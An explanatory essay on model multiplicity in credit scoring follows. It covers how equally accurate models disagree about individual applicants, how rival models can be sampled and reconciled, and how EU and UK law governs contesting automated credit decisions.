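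However, the 78 models aren't a random sample, because they came from ten runs of a search that kept the fairest models it found. Every model also had to treat signs of rehabilitation as lowering the risk, and Singh and Castillo suggest that such requirements reduced disagreement by ruling out eccentric models. But when Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues required similar fairness from models using their hiring data, the models disagreed more, so the effect of extra requirements evidently isn't predictable.

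The evidence on credit is thinner. Frohnapfel and colleagues included datasets of credit-card customers and German borrowers, but balanced both so that half the people were bad risks. Real lenders see far fewer defaults and set their thresholds accordingly. Ana's lender could therefore learn little about its own applicants from even an exact disagreement rate in such data, and would have to measure how often its own models disagree.

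### Why a single favourable rival proves little

The apnea result is an example of something more general. Suppose Ana's lender tests its model on n past cases, and someone adds one exception to the model, "approve Ana". If Ana were one of the test cases, the exception would change the measured accuracy by at most 1/n, which is a hundredth of a percentage point with 10,000 cases. But the lender refused her and doesn't know whether she would have repaid, so she isn't a test case and the measured accuracy wouldn't change at all.

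A tolerance of one percentage point allows much more disagreement. On 10,000 test cases, a rival could reverse 100 correct decisions and still qualify. Another rival could reverse a different 100, and so on until every decision has been reversed by at least one rival. Ambiguity is therefore 100 percent if every conceivable model counts. Researchers measure lower figures only because they limit themselves to particular types of model, such as logistic regressions or small trees.

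Limits of this kind make some people's forecasts harder to reverse. A model must give the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features, so changing the forecast for someone with 20 exact duplicates changes 21 forecasts. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of cases with more than 20 duplicates were ambiguous. In the rearrest data, 98 percent of cases involving Hispanic defendants were ambiguous, compared with 49 percent for white defendants and 39 percent for Black defendants. A likely reason is that a model loses little overall accuracy by changing its forecasts for a small group, and in the researchers' artificial data the smaller group did have more ambiguous cases. This is a serious worry about how models treat minorities, and also a reason not to treat the existence of a rival model as a sign that a particular refusal was wrong.

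Black and colleagues note that whether someone could reasonably find a favourable model in practice depends on the developer's choices and on the person. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that almost any single decision can be reversed with almost no change in measured accuracy, including on credit data.

Ana needs to know how often accurate models approve her when nobody is looking for one that does. If she hired an expert who produced one such model, this would show only that the expert was competent. The lender's own expert could likewise produce an accurate model refusing any given customer the lender had approved.

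### Drawing rivals without regard to the applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues require the rival models to be drawn at random from the process that produced the deployed model, independently of the applicant's features. Their theorem is about the lender's own process, so a vote among models from another source gives the wrong number.

Requiring every run to be counted restrains both sides from presenting only the models that favour them. Suppose one run in 1,000 of the lender's process produces a model that would approve a certain applicant. An expert who ran the process 3,000 times would get about three such models and could present them as three independent findings in the applicant's favour, even though only about 0.1 percent of all the models would approve the applicant. A lender could mislead in the same way by retraining in batches and disclosing only the batch that suited it.

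Listing every good model doesn't solve the problem, because a list counts each model equally. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that ordinary training produces some models much more often than others. Suppose the list has one tree that approves Ana and 50 slight variations on another tree that refuses her. The count is 50 to 1 against her, even if training would produce the approving tree half the time. Drawing models from the lender's process weights each one by how often that process would produce it.

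What counts as one draw isn't always obvious. Many developers train a batch of models and deploy the best. If Ana's lender trained 50 and kept the best, a rival would be the best of another batch of 50, so a sample of 100 rivals would require 5,000 training runs. Using the models in the original batch that scored nearly as well as the best would avoid this extra training. That is reasonable if the differences in their test scores are too small to show which is better. But these models were all compared on the same test data and will probably disagree less than the best models from separate batches would.

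### What 20 or 100 models can show

If a fraction v of all the models the process could produce would approve someone, the share in a random sample of m models will typically miss v by about

√( v(1 − v) / m )

and will be within twice that distance about 95 percent of the time. For Ana, with an observed share of 40 percent, this gives:

| Models sampled | Approving models | Likely range for the true share | Upper limit if no model had approved |
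|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 19% to 61% | 14% |
| 100 | 40 | 30% to 50% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 37% to 43% | 0.3% |

With 20 models, the lender can't tell whether most of its possible models would approve Ana or refuse her. With 100, it can be fairly sure that approving models are not a large majority, but it can't conclude much else. A rule that depended on whether the share of approving models was above or below 50 percent would often need hundreds of models.

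A small sample works much better for choosing which refusals to review. Suppose the lender reviews any refusal that at least 2 of 20 sampled models would reverse. If 40 percent of all the rival models would reverse a refusal, it would get a review more than 99.9 percent of the time. If only 1 percent would, it would get one about 2 percent of the time. Between those shares, a review would depend partly on luck, with a 61 percent chance at a share of 10 percent.

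A small sample of models tends to understate the smaller vote share, but the gap shrinks as the sample grows. If the true split is 50/50, the estimated smaller share averages 41 percent with 20 models and 46 percent with 100.

The last column matters for Carla, whom all 100 models refuse. Her result suggests that no more than about 3 percent of the lender's possible models would approve her, but it doesn't show whether those models are right. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that a vote may be unanimous only because the sampled models are too similar. Training more models in the same way makes the vote share more precise but doesn't make the sample more varied.

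### How the tolerance changes the answer

The tolerance should depend on how well the test can tell models apart. Suppose two models disagree about 100 of 1,000 test cases, and exactly one of them is right in each. If the models are equally good, each will be right about 50 times, give or take 5, so the difference between their scores will typically be about 10 cases, or one percentage point. A model that does one point worse on this test may well be just as good.

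For a large bank with 100,000 test cases and the same rate of disagreement, chance would typically produce a difference of only 0.1 points. A model that does a full point worse on the test is therefore almost certainly a worse model, at least for the kind of borrower in the test, and the bank would be right to exclude it. Watson-Daniels and colleagues similarly recommend a tolerance that reflects the uncertainty in the deployed model's measured performance, which a developer can estimate by resampling.

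Researchers often use wider tolerances. Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed a gap of ten percentage points in one of their main experiments, which predicted whether people were employed. The best model was 77.6 percent accurate, so a model with 67.6 percent accuracy qualified, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right about 53 percent of the time. In their comparison across many datasets, they chose each tolerance so that at least 200 of 2,000 models would qualify. These choices are sensible for studying a measuring technique, but if Ana relied on a rival model that was ten points less accurate, her lender could fairly reply that it wasn't equally good.

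Suppose, for illustration, that Ana's 100 models were the best half of 200 that the lender had trained:

| Distance from the best model | Models included | Would approve Ana | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 points | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Up to 0.5 points | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Up to 2 points | 200 | 110 | 55% |

The lender would like to report the first row and Ana the last, so someone has to set the tolerance before either of them sees the result of the vote. Reporting the vote at several tolerances would also help. Here the models that approve Ana tend to be slightly less accurate, which gives the lender a modest reason to side with the others. The lender would not have that reason if the share had stayed at 40 percent in every row.

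Watson-Daniels and colleagues also got considerably different results depending on which measure of performance rivals had to match: the best model's training loss, its ranking of people from low to high risk, or the fit between its forecasts and actual rates. A lender with a threshold of 0.70 should arguably compare models by the profit they would earn at that threshold, because two equally accurate models could differ in profit if one made more of the expensive mistakes.

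### Which design choices may vary

A lender could also produce agreement among its models by changing very little between training runs. Standard logistic regression has a single best set of weights for a given set of records, so retraining with a new random seed returns practically the same model. If Ana's lender used that method and changed only the seed, it would accurately report a vote share of either 0 or 100 percent for everyone, but this wouldn't show whether other equally good models disagree.

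Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how much the choice of training records matters by inventing a population in which half the people belonged to a group with completely mixed outcomes. A good measure should show models evenly split on those people. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 records, varying only the settings and seeds, they missed much of this disagreement. They found most of it with 200 trees, each trained on a different resample of 800 records. The pattern held in nearly all their comparisons on real data, including the credit data.

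This is good evidence that the records should vary, but the people in the mixed group had a true probability of exactly 0.50, the threshold, which makes them extreme versions of Ben. The experiment shows that resampling can find close calls, but not how well it finds people like Ana, whose true probability may be far from the threshold on either side.

Resampling can also exaggerate how much models disagree. In the employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues compared models trained on resamples of 2,800 or 4,200 records with models trained on entirely new sets of 7,000. The resampled models produced more near-even splits, probably in part because each had seen less data. A lender that deploys a model trained on all its records should therefore make each resample as large as the full dataset. Otherwise it will measure the instability of models trained on less data than the one it deploys.

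A sensible rule is to let rival models differ from the lender's only in what the lender left to chance or habit, and not in choices it can defend. Rivals could then use a different random seed or learning rate. But if the lender left out postcodes to avoid discrimination, models that use postcodes wouldn't count, however accurate they were. The type of model is harder to classify. Frohnapfel and colleagues hold it fixed and say their results depend on that choice, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues let even deliberate choices vary, provided each fits the data and what the developer knows about the problem.

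Any such rule gives the lender an incentive to invent reasons for its choices after a complaint. Black and colleagues propose that developers record their requirements and justifications, which would help here as long as the record predates the complaint. They would also have developers record the limits on their search for other models, such as money, staff and data, so that an outsider can judge whether the search was reasonably thorough.

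### Who can produce the evidence

Ana has neither the lender's records nor its training code, so she can't use its process to train even one rival model. Stewart's proposed right to test a system with changed inputs wouldn't give her a rival either, because it would only let her test the model that refused her. She could learn, for example, what that model would have done if her income were higher.

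The lender can do the work, and the cost depends mainly on how often it updates its model, because it can use the same rivals for every applicant. If a training run costs $500, 100 rivals cost $50,000. That is 25 cents per application for a lender with 200,000 applications, but $25 for a small lender with 2,000. Simple scoring models cost far less to train. Black and colleagues point out that developers already try many settings when they build a model, so the lender may be able to get some of its rivals by keeping models that would otherwise be thrown away.

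Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that every rival model would have to meet strict standards of fairness and accountability. This seems less demanding than it sounds, because the lender only has to check that it could lawfully have deployed each of the 100 models, not prepare them all for deployment, and much of that checking can be automated. They also ask whether an organisation that can't support challenges to a decision should automate it at all. That is a fair question for a large bank, but a small lender might reasonably respond by switching to a simpler model that it can afford to retrain.

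Lenders that buy a model from a vendor can't retrain it, so Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that the vendor supply a tool that reports the conflict ratio for any person the lender assesses. They argue that this could help vendors comply with the EU's AI Act. The arrangement makes sense because the vendor has the training data and only the lender knows who will apply. But the vendor would also choose the rival models, even though their disagreement could reflect badly on its own product.

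By the time Ana complains, her lender may have replaced the model, added new loans to its records and changed its software. Retraining then would show how the new process treats her, but little about the model used to refuse her. The lender could preserve everything it needs to repeat the old process, including the data, the code and the exact features it recorded for her. Storing the rival models along with the deployed one is simpler, and Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend keeping a small number of alternatives for this purpose. Nobody can have tailored these rivals to Ana, because they existed before she applied.

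Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosing this evidence than to disclosing most other evidence. Ana needs only the vote share, the range of forecasts, the number of models, the tolerance and a list of what varied, not the rival models' weights or other borrowers' records. Someone who submitted thousands of applications might infer how the models work from these reports, but a lender can limit queries and round the figures.

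Secrecy makes it hard for Ana to check the lender's work. The lender could have chosen a narrow tolerance, varied only the random seeds or discarded an inconvenient batch, and her report would look the same. An independent assessor could examine the process under a duty of confidentiality, choose the seeds and publish the settings before any applicant's results are known. Stewart proposes a similar arrangement for testing high-risk systems, in which licensed representatives would have access on behalf of the people affected. One assessment could cover every applicant the model refuses until the lender next retrains it, so Ana would not need to pay for her own.

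## Whether better modelling can settle the disagreement

The lender's models may split 40 to 60 over Ana, but the lender can change its models. Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if two models disagree substantially about many people, data on what happened to such people will prove at least one model wrong and show how to improve it. So even when two models that often disagree are equally accurate, at least one of them can be improved.

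Some arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose the lender counts repayment as 1 and default as 0, squares the distance between each forecast and the outcome, and takes the average. This is the model's squared error, and no model can expect a lower one than the true probabilities would get. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use a known identity about what happens when someone averages two models' forecasts:

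error of the averaged model = average error of the two models − (average squared difference between them) / 4

If a firm can combine or correct equally good models to get a better one, choosing among them isn't the best it can do by its own standards, contrary to what Creel and Hellman said. For example, if two models each have an error of 0.20 and their forecasts always differ by 0.20, the averaged model has an error of 0.19.

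### One round of Reconcile

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein call their procedure Reconcile. The lender chooses a margin, which is how far apart two forecasts must be to count as a disagreement, and the share of people on whom it will tolerate disagreement. It also needs records with known outcomes that it didn't use to train either model. It then does the following:

1. Find everyone whose two forecasts differ by more than the margin. Stop if they are less than the tolerated share.
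2. Put the people whom the first model scores higher in one group and the people whom the second scores higher in another.
3. In each group, compare each model's average forecast with the fraction who actually repaid.
4. Find the worst mismatch, measured as the group's share of all people times the square of the gap.
5. Shift that model's forecasts for everyone in that group by the size of the gap, and start again.

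Let F be one of the 40 models that score Ana at 0.89 and G one of the 60 that score her at 0.54. The lender sets the margin at 0.20 and the share at 5 percent, and it has 10,000 suitable records. We assume for now that these records include plenty of people like Ana.

| Group | People | F's average | G's average | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F higher by more than 0.20 | 600 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 60% |
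| G higher by more than 0.20 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 75% |

The models disagree about 8 percent of people, so the lender continues the procedure. The worst mismatch is F's forecast for the 600, which is 0.29 too high on average. The lender subtracts 0.29 from F's forecast for each of them, which lowers Ana's from 0.89 to 0.60. If the original gap was about the same for all 600, the models now disagree only about the other 200 people, or 2 percent, so the procedure stops.

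Both models now refuse Ana. If 85 percent of the 600 had repaid, the lender would have raised G's forecasts by 0.31 instead, and both models would approve her. The 40 to 60 vote does not affect either result.

### Why the corrections run out

If F's forecasts for a group are all more than 0.20 above G's, at least one model's average forecast must differ from the group's actual repayment rate by 0.10 or more. If the models disagree by more than 0.20 about at least 5 percent of people, those people can be split into a group for whom F's forecast is higher and a group for whom G's is higher, and the larger group contains at least 2.5 percent of all people.

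Shifting a model's forecasts by the gap reduces its squared error by exactly the group's share times the gap squared. In the example, that is 0.06 × 0.29², or about 0.005. The smallest improvement in any round is 0.025 × 0.10² = 0.00025, or 0.000125 after a small rounding step in the full procedure. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. If both models start with a squared error of 0.20, the lender needs at most 0.40 / 0.000125 = 3,200 rounds.

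When the procedure stops, the two models differ by more than the margin for less than the chosen share of people, and neither model is less accurate than it was at the start.

Researchers keep finding equally good models that disagree. Roth and colleagues say this is because developers usually look for the best model of a particular type, such as a small decision tree. Reconcile can produce a model that fits no standard type, because it adds corrections for whichever people the two models disagree about.

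These corrections can be hard to explain to an applicant. Suppose F scores two people at 0.80, while G scores one at 0.59 and the other at 0.61. The first person's forecasts differ by 0.21, so F's forecast drops by 0.29 to 0.51. The second person's differ by 0.19, so F's forecast stays at 0.80. A lender using F would now refuse one and approve the other, though both models originally gave them nearly identical scores. A lender that has to give reasons for its refusals might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate scorecard.

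### Forecasts that agree and decisions that don't

Another problem is that Reconcile counts the second applicant's forecasts as agreement, even though F approves at 0.80 and G refuses at 0.61. It would do the same for Ben, whose forecasts of 0.71 and 0.66 are only 0.05 apart.

Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, prove that Reconcile can even make decisions worse. Their example is a hospital that treats anyone whose forecast probability of illness is above 0.50. With one choice of numbers, it looks like this:

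| Half of the patients | Truth | First model | Second model | First model after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Healthy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Type 2 | Ill | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Half of all patients are ill, but the first model's average forecast is 0.30, so Reconcile adds 0.20 to each of its forecasts. This lowers the model's squared error from 0.40 to 0.36 but makes the treatment decisions worse. Under the original forecasts nobody is treated, which is right for the healthy half. Under the corrected forecasts, all the healthy patients are treated and none of the ill ones are.

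The example is contrived, since both models rank the patients backwards and a constant forecast of 0.50 would beat both, but it shows that lower squared error doesn't guarantee better decisions. A lender should check how a correction changes decisions at its own threshold before adopting it.

Du and colleagues' modified procedure, ReDCal, looks for people for whom the models' forecasts favour different actions and, by at least one model's forecast, the choice matters by more than a set threshold. After correcting the average forecast, it splits people by whether the corrected forecasts favour treatment, then adjusts the forecasts until their average matches the outcomes in each group. They prove that this can't make decisions much worse. In a test on images of skin lesions, using two neural networks that were each about 88 percent accurate, ReDCal improved treatment decisions more than Reconcile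 did but reduced squared error less. A lender could use ReDCal to catch cases like Ben's if it set the threshold low enough.

### Tests on real data

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) were the first to implement Reconcile, in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. They ran it on five well-known datasets, including the 1,000 German credit records, with the same margin of 0.20 and share of 5 percent as in the example above. To get models that disagreed, they used different types of model, or trained the same type on separate sets of people or features.

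The procedure finished within seven rounds in all 4,517 runs, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. In nearly all cases, no disagreements larger than the margin remained, even on records held back for testing. Squared error generally fell as well.

This is good evidence that Reconcile works quickly, but the models did not always start out equally accurate. Behzad and colleagues accepted pairs whose squared errors differed by up to 0.05, so one might start at 0.17 and the other at 0.22. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from bringing a weaker model up to the level of a better one. Models that differ only in their random seeds might need less correction.

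Ana's lender has 100 models, but Reconcile takes only two at a time. Behzad and colleagues reconcile two, keep one of the results, reconcile it with a third, and so on. They describe this as reaching a consensus, unlike a majority vote, which settles the decision but leaves the models in disagreement. The order affects the result. On a dataset about income, one order gave a final error of 0.155 and another 0.146. On the COMPAS data, changing the order could change the remaining measured disagreement by more than 0.1. A lender that picked an order without thinking would bring back some of the arbitrariness it was trying to remove. It could at least try several orders and keep the most accurate result.

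A simpler approach is to build models that hardly change when the lender retrains them. Eaton and colleagues study several ways to do this. One is stacking, which trains many models and then fits a formula that combines their forecasts. They prove that if two developers each stack k models drawn from the same process, the expected average squared difference between their results is at most

4 × (expected error with k models − expected error with 2k models)

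The lender can keep doubling the number of models until the error almost stops falling. If going from 50 to 100 models reduces the error by 0.0005, two separately built stacks of 50 should have an average squared difference of at most 0.002. That would still allow a gap as large as Ana's, 0.35, for about 1.6 percent of applicants.

Stacking could resolve Ana's complaint that her result depended on a seed, but it can't guarantee that the stable answer is right. Eaton and colleagues give an example in which one rare model is perfect and nearly all the others are useless. Small stacks agree closely because they almost never include the perfect model. Carla's position is similar because all 100 models underestimate her by the same amount.

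### The groups one person belongs to

Reconcile corrected Ana's forecast using the repayment rate of 600 people about whom two models disagreed. But Ana belongs to many other groups. Perhaps 60 percent of those 600 people repaid, compared with 82 percent of applicants who had never missed a rent payment and 71 percent of people in her line of work. It is unclear which rate should be used for her forecast.

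Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Using everything known about Ana doesn't solve it, because there may be no past borrower exactly like her. Using less means choosing what to leave out, and different choices give different rates.

Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, illustrate the problem with the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, a New Jersey toll collector caught at Kennedy Airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. The court had to estimate how much he had smuggled on what may have been eight trips. A government statistician used data on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between September 1990 and December 1991. If he had used data on smugglers caught anywhere, or even on toll collectors, he could have got a very different answer. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an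 article in the Columbia Law Review, notes that people can manipulate statistics by choosing which group to use, and that the same difficulty arises in property valuation and in lawsuits over toxic substances.

Chang and colleagues argue that this is the same problem as predictive multiplicity, in which several models that give everyone an individual forecast fit the data. The data don't determine Ana's number, whether the lender gives her the rate of a group she belongs to or the forecast of one of these models. The advantage of starting from models is that their forecasts imply group rates, which the lender can check.

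Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, separate estimating one person's probability from making predictions about many people at once, and argue that scale helps. A lender with one applicant and two conflicting forecasts has nothing to check them against, but a lender with thousands of such conflicts can look at how the loans turned out.

Even if a model matches the outcomes in every group anyone thinks to check, another model could match them too and still give Ana a different forecast.

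### Agreement without truth

Roth and colleagues show why their method guarantees agreement but not truth by imagining someone who tries to forecast rain from the date alone. Perhaps every day has a 50 percent chance of rain. Or perhaps God chose half the days at random before time began, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the others. Each date occurs only once, so records of rain can't distinguish these two worlds.

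The same is true of the 600 borrowers. Each might have had a 0.60 chance of repaying, or 360 might have been certain to repay and 240 certain to default. If no two borrowers have the same recorded features, the repayment record is consistent with both possibilities. Someone could still refute the forecast of 0.60 for everyone by producing a model that predicted better on new borrowers. Until someone does, two models that both forecast 0.60 for Ana will continue to match, whether or not that is her actual chance of repaying.

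Höltgen (2026) goes further in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* and argues that every probability is the output of some method of prediction. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, presumably by looking up women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped women differently could have given her a different number. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what Ana's probability is without first choosing how to describe her.

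This complicates the idea of a warranted decision, which assumes that Ana has a true probability of repaying. Fixing the recorded features removes part of the difficulty. If 20,000 borrowers share Ana's exact features, their repayment rate is a reasonable measure of her probability. If nobody shares them, a true probability can still be defined, but it may never be possible to learn it from the data. Under Freiesleben and colleagues' standard for reversal, Ana then has to prove something that neither she nor the lender can find out.

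Höltgen also explains why lenders can manage without knowing it. Forecasts that add up to the right number of events are good enough for someone who cares equally about each event, even though they don't show which events will occur. A lender with 600 similar loans is in this position, since its profit depends on how many borrowers repay. Ana cares about one loan, so a forecast that is right on average over the 600 may satisfy the lender and still harm her.

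### Small groups and missing outcomes

Reconcile needs enough data to measure each disagreement. The amount that Roth and colleagues prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (share³ × margin²)

For a margin of 0.20 and a share of 5 percent, this comes to 200,000 records, and some constants raise it further. Getting forecasts to within one percentage point for 99 percent of people would take around 10 billion records. These are worst-case figures, and Behzad and colleagues got good results with far fewer records. But they made the corrections using only a fifth of each dataset, or 200 people in the German credit data. Five percent of that is 10 people, and a repayment rate measured on 10 people can easily be off by 15 percentage points.

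Rare kinds of applicant have even less protection. Behzad and colleagues prove that if one model is accurate about a minority group, reconciling it with a worse model will bring the worse one close to its accuracy, provided the group's share of the population is at least

√(4 × margin + 3 × share)

At the settings they used, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least √0.95, or about 97 percent, of the population. Their experiment was more encouraging. They gave one model random forecasts for the second-largest racial group in each dataset, and after reconciliation that model did almost as well on the group as the better model. This result may not hold for a group with only a few dozen members.

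More data would help, but each past loan adds little information. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) argue that some disagreement arises because developers want to learn probabilities but can observe only yes-or-no outcomes. The same borrowers, with the same chances of repaying, might have had different luck, and the lender would then have trained a different model. They propose estimating how arbitrary each person's forecast is and using that estimate to decide when a model should abstain and where to collect more data.

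Sometimes the outcomes exist but nobody has recorded them properly. In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo used an algorithm to label what had happened to people after their release from prison, which staff had done by hand. This produced many more labelled outcomes, which made the risk models more accurate and narrowed the differences in error rates between groups. A lender can't do the same for applicants it refused, because they have no repayment outcomes to label.

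The worked example assumed that this problem didn't arise. If the lender has always used G, it has refused everyone G scored at 0.54, so it has no repayment rate for the people in Ana's group. It might have results for people whom G scored at 0.72 and F at 0.95, a gap that also counts as a disagreement. Running Reconcile on those results would shift Ana's forecast too, on the untested assumption that G's error is the same for people the lender refuses as for people it approves. Roth and colleagues assume that the data represent the population of interest, but a lender's own loans don't.

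The lender could instead correct forecasts only for the kinds of people it has lent to. But G already approves them all. Raising their forecasts would change no decisions, and lowering them would turn some approvals into refusals, so reconciling in this way could never get Ana a loan. She needs the results of trial loans to people like her, or records from a lender that approved such people.

### Contesting the model

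Roth and colleagues also design what they call a contestable model, which comes with data reserved for testing challenges. A challenger names a group of people and claims that the model's forecasts for them are wrong on average. The challenge succeeds only if the group is large enough and the error big enough, in which case the forecasts are corrected for the whole group. Because a little random noise is added to each test, the same data can be used to test a very large number of challenges.

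With a million test records, the group's share of the population times the size of its average error has to be at least about 0.01, ignoring constants. The 600 people in the example pass, at 0.06 × 0.29 = 0.017. Carla's forecast is 0.25 too low, so people like her would have to make up at least about 4 percent of the population. This is a better route for her than pointing to a vote, because it doesn't require any models to disagree. But her lender has few records of people like her, so she would probably lose anyway.

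A successful challenge changes the model for everyone in the group, and not always in the challenger's favour. If someone pointed out that F and G disagree about people like Ana, the lender would have good reason to correct one of them and decide her case again. In the worked example, the lender refuses her again. Any approved applicants in the group whose loans depended on F's high forecasts would also look like worse risks. Widespread disagreement is therefore a strong reason to correct the model and reconsider the decisions that relied on it, but the lender can't know which decisions should change until it has seen the outcomes.

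Any finite amount of correction will leave models disagreeing about some people. Roth and colleagues give the example of Kasey, who is among the last 1 percent on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They suggest that a panel of experts could look at such cases, or that the decision-maker could use whichever forecast is better for Kasey. They say the decision-maker can bear the consequences because there are so few people like him. With 10,000 applicants, Ana's lender would make at most 100 extra loans. If the true probability were 0.54 for all of them, it would expect to lose 160 in total, about what it earns on 84 loans to borrowers at 0.89.

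That is a reasonable policy for a lender that can bear the cost, as long as it chooses the two models in advance. If Kasey could search for a third model, he would nearly always find a favourable one. The 1 percent could also all fall in one group, and would be a fifth of that group if it made up 5 percent of applicants. And the policy would give Kasey the loan because people like him are rare, without any new evidence that he is likely to repay it.

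## What European and British law lets a person contest

Ana's lender could choose to reconcile its models or give her the better of two forecasts, but what she can demand depends on the law where she lives. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, she can usually get a review, often without showing that anything went wrong. She would find it harder to learn how the lender's models disagreed, and no statute discussed here requires the lender to reverse a refusal because of that disagreement.

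| Law | Evidence that the models disagree | Review | Reversal on that ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes if the lender ran the rival models on her, otherwise doubtful | Yes, if no human took part in the refusal | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Arguable | Yes, even if a human took part | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Unlikely | No | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Much as under the GDPR, with weaker case law | Yes, if no human took a meaningful part | No |

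### Article 22 and what it leaves out

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Ana's rejection therefore qualifies if the model's output went into a rejection letter without human review.

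Article 22 may not cover Ben's refusal. If the lender sends every forecast between 0.65 and 0.75 to a loan officer, and the officer really decides, then a person refused him and Article 22 doesn't apply. Ana gets its protection only because her forecast falls outside that range.

Article 22 prohibits a lender from automating such decisions unless this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If no exception applies, the automated refusal was unlawful. But that complaint would be equally valid if all 100 models had refused Ana. The obvious remedy is also only a lawful decision, which could be another refusal.

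Article 22 does not specify what counts as a good ground for contesting a decision, who has to prove it, how strong the proof must be, or what the lender must do if the person is right. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in their 2021 article *The Right to Contest AI*, call the right "barely articulated". They compare it with older systems for disputing decisions, such as credit card chargebacks, and sort these by whether the law sets detailed rules or a loose standard, and whether it gives people only a procedure or also a substantive claim. Ana knows she may contest the decision but, unlike a cardholder disputing a charge, she doesn't know which errors count or how long the lender has to respond.

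Emre Bayamlıoğlu (2022) treats the right to contest as the core of Article 22 and reasons that if a person is entitled to contest a decision, the decision-maker has to disclose whatever a real challenge requires. This is a sensible reading of a vague right, and Ana will need it when she asks about the other 99 models.

The vagueness also helps Ana in one respect, because Article 22 sets no triggering standard. Huang and Grote would make a person show a serious possibility of error before getting a review, but under Article 22 she can demand human intervention on the day of the refusal without showing anything. She needs the 40 to 60 split only once the review is under way, and the law has no overturning standard for how much weight the reviewer should give it.

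### When the score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy their scores, which raises the question of whom a refused applicant should complain to. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, answered that question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), generally known as the SCHUFA case. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

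A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and to delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it invoked trade secrecy to withhold the factors it had used and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

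The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The CJEU worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain the score.

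That reasoning suits evidence of model disagreement well, because only the agency can retrain the model. If the bank refused Ana because of a score it bought, SCHUFA gives her rights against the agency, which could tell her how other models would have scored her. She would first have to show that the bank relied heavily on the score. If the bank combined it with its own model and a loan officer's judgement, the ruling might not apply.

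National law may authorise automated decisions only if it includes suitable safeguards. Using the wording of Recital 71, the CJEU read these as including a duty to use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and to minimise the risk of errors. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German law on scoring was a valid authorisation. That law requires a "scientifically recognised" statistical method and data that are demonstrably relevant to the forecast. This test would not help Ana much, because logistic regression is a scientifically recognised method, payment history is relevant, and a lender could meet both requirements with each of 100 models that disagree about her.

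In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg found that SCHUFA's scoring breached Article 22 and awarded the claimant 1,000 euros. This was a first-instance judgment, and German courts have ruled both for and against such claims. Later that year Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company 492,000 euros. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, then failed to give them proper reasons when they asked. The compensation and the fine depended on whether the company had the right to automate and whether it explained the decision, not on whether an equally good model would have approved the applicant.

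### A mobile phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile operator refused CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. She asked how the agency had reached that result, and it replied that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

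An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the agency supplied nothing more. The Vienna city authorities, who were supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the ranges within which different facts earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

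In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to information about themselves, includes a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The explanation is mainly meant to let the person contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

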